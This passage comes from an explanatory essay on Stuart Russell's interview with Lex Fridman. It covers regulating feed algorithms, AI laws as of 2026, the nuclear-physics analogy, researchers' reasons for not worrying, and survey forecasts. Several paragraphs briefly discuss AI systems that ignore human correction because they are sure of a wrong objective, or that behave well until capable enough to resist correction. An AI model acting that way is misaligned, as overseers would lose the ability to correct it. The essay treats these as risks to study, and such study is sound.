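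The examples differ in visibility as well as number. The surgeon sees the patient die, but nobody sees a feed move a reader's opinion by two points, even though many small shifts could matter in a close election. But a company can try software on a random sample of users first and withdraw it overnight. Companies already run such trials all the time, mostly to measure engagement, so they notice a fall in clicks long before they notice political harm.

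Fridman then gave the economists' reply that the market itself provides the oversight, because people will stop using the product of a company that corrupts society (56:12). Russell said "We shall see", and added that the company might by then have "broken the political system that enables capitalism to function". Fridman answered that perhaps it had only changed the system, and that change is often painful.

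Russell could have drawn a better reply from his own argument. The market corrects a company when dissatisfied customers leave, but the reader in the invented example clicks more after the feed has changed them, and so looks satisfied. A reader who does leave still lives among voters whom the feed has changed. Economists call this kind of harm to third parties an externality, and most accept that markets handle externalities badly. Market pressure works better against harms that users or advertisers notice and dislike, such as spam.

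### What Russell wanted from regulators

Fridman asked whether governments could oversee technology this new (57:00). Russell thought they could, but expected it to take time, as the FDA's system had. Drug trials have stages, each with its own criteria, and he said nobody had thought about what the stages would be for algorithms. He proposed two things governments could do immediately.

One was to set standards on bias. Russell said researchers had a good technical understanding of how to detect algorithms that reproduce bias in their data, how to correct them, and what drawbacks the correction would have. New York City has since required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Technical understanding does not settle which standard to adopt, because several reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. For example, an algorithm whose risk scores mean the same thing for two groups may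 still wrongly flag members of one group more often.

His other proposal was that machines should always identify themselves as machines. He asked what social benefit there could be in fooling people (58:59). Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found that people playing a repeated game of cooperation cooperated more with a bot when they took it for a human. That seems a weak reason to permit deception in general, but it shows that disclosure can reduce cooperation. Russell noted that California's law, which took effect in July 2019, covered only bots used to deceive people in a sale or to influence a vote. Since January 2026 another California law has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI wherever a reasonable person might be misled. The European Union's AI Act goes further, and since August 2026 has required all AI systems that deal directly with people to disclose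 that they are AI unless it is obvious, with an exception for some police work. The law has come closer to this proposal than to anything else Russell asked for.

### The law in December 2026

Russell's complaint that there were "absolutely no controls at all" (53:49) is no longer true of the developers of the most capable AI models. The table lists the main American laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Status | Main requirements |
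|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, federal | Bill | Checks by independent verifiers, no binding federal safety standards |
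| MONITOR Act, federal | Bill | Approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, federal | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards |

California's law relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits address that weakness. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes them in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first of their kind in any state.

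The MONITOR Act is the closest proposal to FDA-style regulation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress makes a similar argument, citing the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first limited to a small group at the government's request and released widely after the administration agreed. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

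Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The accord that set this deadline is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

These measures mostly don't cover Russell's example. They apply to the most powerful models, and New York's applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so his undergraduates could still release a new feed without asking anyone. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, wrote of Congress in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026): "We failed on social media (and still are)." The EU has done more. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms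 to assess the risks they pose to elections and public debate, submit to yearly independent audits, and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

### The case against approval before release

A drug trial works because researchers know what to measure. They give a fixed compound to patients with a specific disease and count recoveries and side effects. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer may change it every few weeks. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* opposes leaving the testing to a government agency because "the tests don't exist yet". Russell had conceded much the same about trial stages for AI.

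An approving agency also has to finish its reviews on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a scheme in which developers must submit models for evaluation but may release them if the evaluator misses a deadline. If the agency lacked staff or tools, models could be released before it had evaluated them. Without the deadline, any staff shortage would delay releases, and large companies can survive delays more easily than small ones. Regulators also have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a harmful product they approved are visible, while people who went without a useful one seldom know what they missed.

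Political control is a more serious worry, especially for feeds. The Associated Press reports in *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) that officials at the federal AI testing centre, nominally an independent part of the Commerce Department, had been told to report informally to a White House office. A government that could block ranking algorithms could favour the ones that made it look good, which might harm democracy more than the feeds themselves do.

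In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, the Foundation for American Innovation prefers "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023. The government sets the objectives, and licensed private verifiers compete to check that companies meet them. The Foundation expects developers to avoid verifiers who are slow or expensive. But developers might also avoid strict ones, as banks shopped for generous credit ratings before 2008, so the scheme depends on the government's willingness to withdraw licences.

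The burden of proof is the part of the drug model that holds up best against these objections. Russell complained that nobody had asked the makers of click-through optimisation, "Can you show me that it's safe?" (55:53). Regulators could require large platforms to run long randomised trials of how their feeds affect users and to give outside researchers the results, without deciding which algorithm people may see. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X show that such trials are practical.

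## Nuclear physics and the researchers who were not worried

Fridman thought people would probably regulate AI too late. He said that they naturally wait for something to go wrong, and that nobody could talk about the danger of nuclear weapons until the United States had dropped the bomb (1:01:04). He asked whether AI would also have to do obvious damage first. Russell hoped not, and began discussing the history of nuclear physics.

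Russell said physicists knew early in the twentieth century that atoms held a huge amount of energy. H. G. Wells wrote a novel about atomic bombs, and in 1915 the chemist Frederick Soddy estimated that a pound of the new explosive would equal 150 tons of dynamite. The physics establishment refused to believe that anyone could make it. In a speech on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and invented the nuclear chain reaction. He patented it but kept the patent secret because Hitler had just come to power. Russell concluded that oversight was impossible because "we were basically already in an arms race and a war" (1:06:46).

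### What Rutherford and Szilard knew

Russell's account is right in outline, but some details are wrong. Wells's *The World Set Free* appeared in 1914, not 1912. Russell said Soddy's estimate was "about right", but splitting every atom in a pound of uranium releases as much energy as more than 8,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded only about 100 tons per pound because less than 2 per cent of its uranium split.

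Rutherford was also more careful than Russell suggested. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote him as ruling out atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Those means were machines that fired protons at lithium. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million split one. At a million electron volts per proton, the experimenters put in roughly six million times as much energy as they got out. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, calls the remark perfectly reasonable in that context. Newspapers left out that context. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported only that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. But Rutherford's biographer Arthur Eve quotes him as adding, mistakenly, that we were not likely ever to control atomic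 energy to any commercial extent.

The establishment was divided, too. Einstein and Niels Bohr doubted that anyone would harness atomic energy, but Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley thought it was "purely a matter of marksmanship", and Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions when he accepted his Nobel Prize in 1935. Around 1930 Rutherford himself had privately told a senior British defence official that the research might one day matter to the country's defence.

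Russell gave Szilard too much credit when he said Szilard had worked out "basically how to make a bomb". A chain reaction needs an element that releases more neutrons than it absorbs, and Szilard did not know of one. He hoped beryllium would work, but it does not. Badash and colleagues report that in the last days of 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, to which he had assigned the patent, asking it to withdraw the patent. A month later he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and he cabled the Admiralty to ignore his letter. Szilard may have had the idea overnight, but it took five more years to make the discovery that made it usable, and nearly twelve years in all to build the bomb.

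For most of that time there was no nuclear arms race. Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to control the patents and keep certain ideas secret. He had little success because hardly anyone else thought there was anything to control. This fits Russell's point about denial better than his point about war.

The case shows that leading experts can wrongly dismiss a possibility. Bohr said in 1936 that the goal of harnessing nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned, less than three years before the discovery of fission. But the case cannot show how often experts make this mistake, because Russell chose it knowing how it ended. The same history includes speculations that never came true. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would light our bicycles, and in 1903 Rutherford playfully suggested that the right detonator might turn the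 whole planet into helium.

Governments sometimes restrict a technology before it causes a disaster. In a later interview, Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell recalled that governments had met in St Petersburg and banned small exploding bullets in 1868 (he misdated it to 1858). Russia proposed the ban, although its own army had developed the bullet. But armies lost little by giup one kind of bullet, whereas AI companies and governments expect enormous gains from more capable machines.

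### Motivated cognition

Fridman then asked why most AI researchers, the people "really close to the metal", were not concerned (1:07:00). Russell blamed motivated cognition, which means believing what you would like to be true. The thought that your own work might end the human race is unsettling, he said, so you would rather deny it and find a reason why it couldn't happen. He had collected a long list of such reasons from extremely intelligent scientists.

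One argument for not worrying was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Russell said his five-year-old could have seen what was wrong with that. A calculator can't form a plan or act on one, so we can't learn anything from its record about machines that can. Another argument was that superhuman AI might destroy the world in theory, but so might a black hole that happened to appear next to the Earth. Russell replied that nobody is trying to make the black hole. If all the world's physicists were working to put one in near-Earth orbit, people would ask them whether it was safe and "what if you succeed?" (1:09:10).

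Physicists faced a similar question before CERN started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, when it asked a group of them whether the collisions could create dangerous black holes. They pointed out that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harm, but AI researchers have no such natural experiment to cite.

A researcher may believe that AI is safe because the thought is comforting, and still be right. People who warn of disaster have motives too, including attention and research funding. Russell's diagnosis might explain why someone accepts a bad argument, but he still has to show that it is bad. The calculator and black hole arguments are easy to refute. Rodney Brooks and Andrew Ng, who Russell said probably did not share the view that superhuman AI would arrive within 75 years, have better arguments.

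In an essay on the future of robotics and AI, the roboticist Brooks writes that he would never have gone into the field if he had not believed human-level AI was possible. But he thinks people may not be clever enough to build it, and that we are much further from understanding how than others suppose. His best argument about danger is that weaker machines will misbehave before superintelligence arrives, and people will adapt both the machines and their surroundings in response. That has worked for cars and aircraft. It works less well if a machine behaves properly until it is capable enough to resist correction, or if companies release new models faster than anyone can study the old ones.

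Brooks also doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell answers in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article based on his book, that the machine may understand the trouble but have no reason to avoid it if its objective does not mention it. This is a good answer to Brooks's claim about understanding, though it assumes that the machine has a fixed objective of the kind Russell describes.

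Ng, a machine-learning researcher who had led AI work at Google and Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thinks the Mars comparison is misleading, because we are already putting huge resources into making AI capable. He says this is more like moving everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe. Ng's case is stronger as an argument about priorities. Safety work done decades early may not fit the machines eventually built, and it takes researchers away from present harms such as lost jobs. That position was reasonable in 2015, but it is harder to defend now because it depends on the machines being decades away.

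It was not even clear that most researchers were unconcerned. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of the main American AI society. Of the 80 who answered, 92.5 per cent thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) disputed his conclusion that experts saw no threat. Etzioni replied that claims about risk should rest on data such as his. But he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, and someone who expects it in 40 years can still be worried.

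### The AI100 report

Russell's "perfect example of people in denial" (1:12:35) was a report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100). He said it had called superhuman AI "probably not even possible". In a passage about frightening films, AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) states that, unlike in the films, no "race of superhuman robots" is on the horizon "or probably even possible". That claim is narrower, because a race of robots is not the same thing as superhuman AI. Brooks, who thinks human-level AI is possible in principle, and Etzioni were both on the panel.

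Russell's irritation is still understandable. The panel gave no reason for the words "probably even possible", and a reader could easily take them as he did. He compared the statement to leading cancer biologists announcing that a cure was impossible. In his 2019 article, where he quotes the sentence correctly, Russell suspects tribalism, an instinct to defend AI against what look like attacks. It seems at least as likely that the panel was thinking about films and wrote carelessly.

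### The gorilla problem

Fridman then raised a better objection than any on Russell's list, that there is "something paralyzing" about worrying over an outcome that seems logically inevitable when you don't know what it will look like (1:09:53). Russell called this a reasonable point, but said that if we detected an asteroid due in 75 years, we would certainly be doing something about it. Fridman answered that everyone can see an asteroid.

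Russell returned to the question a few minutes later. He said that without an account of how things go wrong, you are stuck with the gorilla problem, his name for the situation of a species overtaken by a more intelligent one (1:13:50). The gorillas' ancestors gave rise to us a few million years ago, and gorillas can now do nothing about it. If that is all you know, the only advice is not to build the machine, which Russell was "not actually proposing" as feasible (1:14:31).

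Russell responded by naming a specific failure, in which a machine is sure of a wrong objective and so has no reason to listen to us. This answers Fridman, because researchers can write down a small model of that failure and test remedies, as they did with the off-switch game. People can also influence what their successors will want, which gorillas never could. But researchers may prepare for the failure they can describe and meet a different one. Whatever goals today's chatbots have, for example, came from training and not from a written list.

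In 2018 Russell said that stopping was very hard and declined to propose it, but he later supported it, at least for a time. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies did not pause, which supported his earlier view that stopping was very hard. In October 2025 he backed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

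In 1927 the bishop of Ripon suggested, not quite seriously, that physicists and chemists should stop work for ten years. The physicist Robert Millikan was furious, and expressed his faith that the creator had put "some foolproof elements" into nature. A pause in AI would be easier to check than the one the bishop suggested, because training the largest models takes data centres that are hard to hide, while a physicist in 1927 needed only a small laboratory.

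### Misuse and overuse

Russell said that two other dangers would remain even if the control problem were solved, one of which was misuse. "Dr. Evil" would not bother with safe designs, and the machines he built to take over the world would get out of control (1:15:55). Russell thought this was partly a matter for the police and partly for the profession, which has to teach people what kinds of AI are safe. He did not mention that a perfectly controllable machine could also be dangerous in Dr. Evil's hands, because deference protects the person giving the orders but protects everyone else only if the machine takes their interests into account.

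The other danger was overuse, which he called the WALL-E problem after the film in which machines look after people who have become obese and helpless. We would hand over the management of civilisation bit by bit, until we were like guests on a cruise ship. Fridman objected that technology in general does this to us. "It does a bit", Russell said, but until now people have had to keep the knowledge of how to run things in their own heads, because a manual can't operate a sewage system (1:18:24). He estimated that passing this knowledge on has taken a trillion person-years, since about 100 billion people have lived and each spent some ten years learning. If a machine understands the sewage system, people no longer have a reason to learn how to run it.

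There is some early evidence of this in medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22 per cent when they worked without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

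Russell thought a well-designed machine would understand that people want autonomy, and would refuse to fly someone who ought to climb Everest to the top. He predicted that we would overrule it "because we are short sighted and lazy" (1:20:14). His own remedy for the control problem makes overruling it easier, since a machine that defers to us will give way when we insist. He recommended E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people forget how their world works and can't repair it.

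### How the forecasts have changed

In 2018 Russell said that the median estimate among AI researchers was 40 to 50 years until superhuman AI, and that researchers in Asia expected it sooner. He himself expected it to take longer (1:11:16). The figures match a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which Asian researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years and North American researchers expected it in 74. Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023.

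| Survey | Researchers | Even chance that machines beat people at every task | Want more priority for safety research | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 48% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 69% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 70% | 5% |

The forecast hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents to the 2023 survey, which Grace reported with Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues, also gave a 10 per cent chance of the same milestone by 2027. These dates are unreliable. When respondents were asked about machines that could do every *occupation*, the even-chance date was 2116, although a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job. Respondents also thought that AI would have at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website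 by 2028, and coding agents can already do that.

Some forecasts are now far shorter than Russell's guess of more than 40 or 50 years. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg means a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, which is a lower bar than beating everyone at everything. He is also one person with a stake in the subject. Even so, Russell's guess looks much too long.

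Russell had also said that superhuman AI needed about half a dozen breakthroughs on the scale of Szilard's, though in the Aventine interview he acknowledged that it might be ten. In his book, he listed language and common sense as one of them. Much of the progress there came from training existing kinds of neural network on far more text, without a single breakthrough like Szilard's, so counting the missing ideas was a poor way to estimate the time left.

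The surveys suggest that researchers took safety more seriously over time without thinking disaster more likely. The share who wanted more priority for safety research rose by 22 points, while the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction stayed at 5 per cent. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question's wording, put that chance at 10 per cent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports suspicions that funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on these risks, influenced the questions. Those suspicions are a reason to read the questions carefully, but, like motivated cognition, they are not a refutation.

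Nuclear physicists also disagreed about whether 10 per cent is a small number. "When Leo Szilard Saw the Future", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells a story in which Enrico Fermi dismissed a chain reaction as a remote possibility. When Isidor Rabi pressed him, Fermi said he meant 10 per cent, which Rabi did not consider remote.

Denial has also become a less convincing explanation for what AI developers do. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Russell signed it, and so did Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and David Silver of Google DeepMind. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have gone on building more capable models. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Russell was warning that the industry was gambling with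 the future of the species. Competition explains this behaviour better than motivated cognition, because a company can accept that the danger is real and still keep building if it expects a rival to build the machine anyway.
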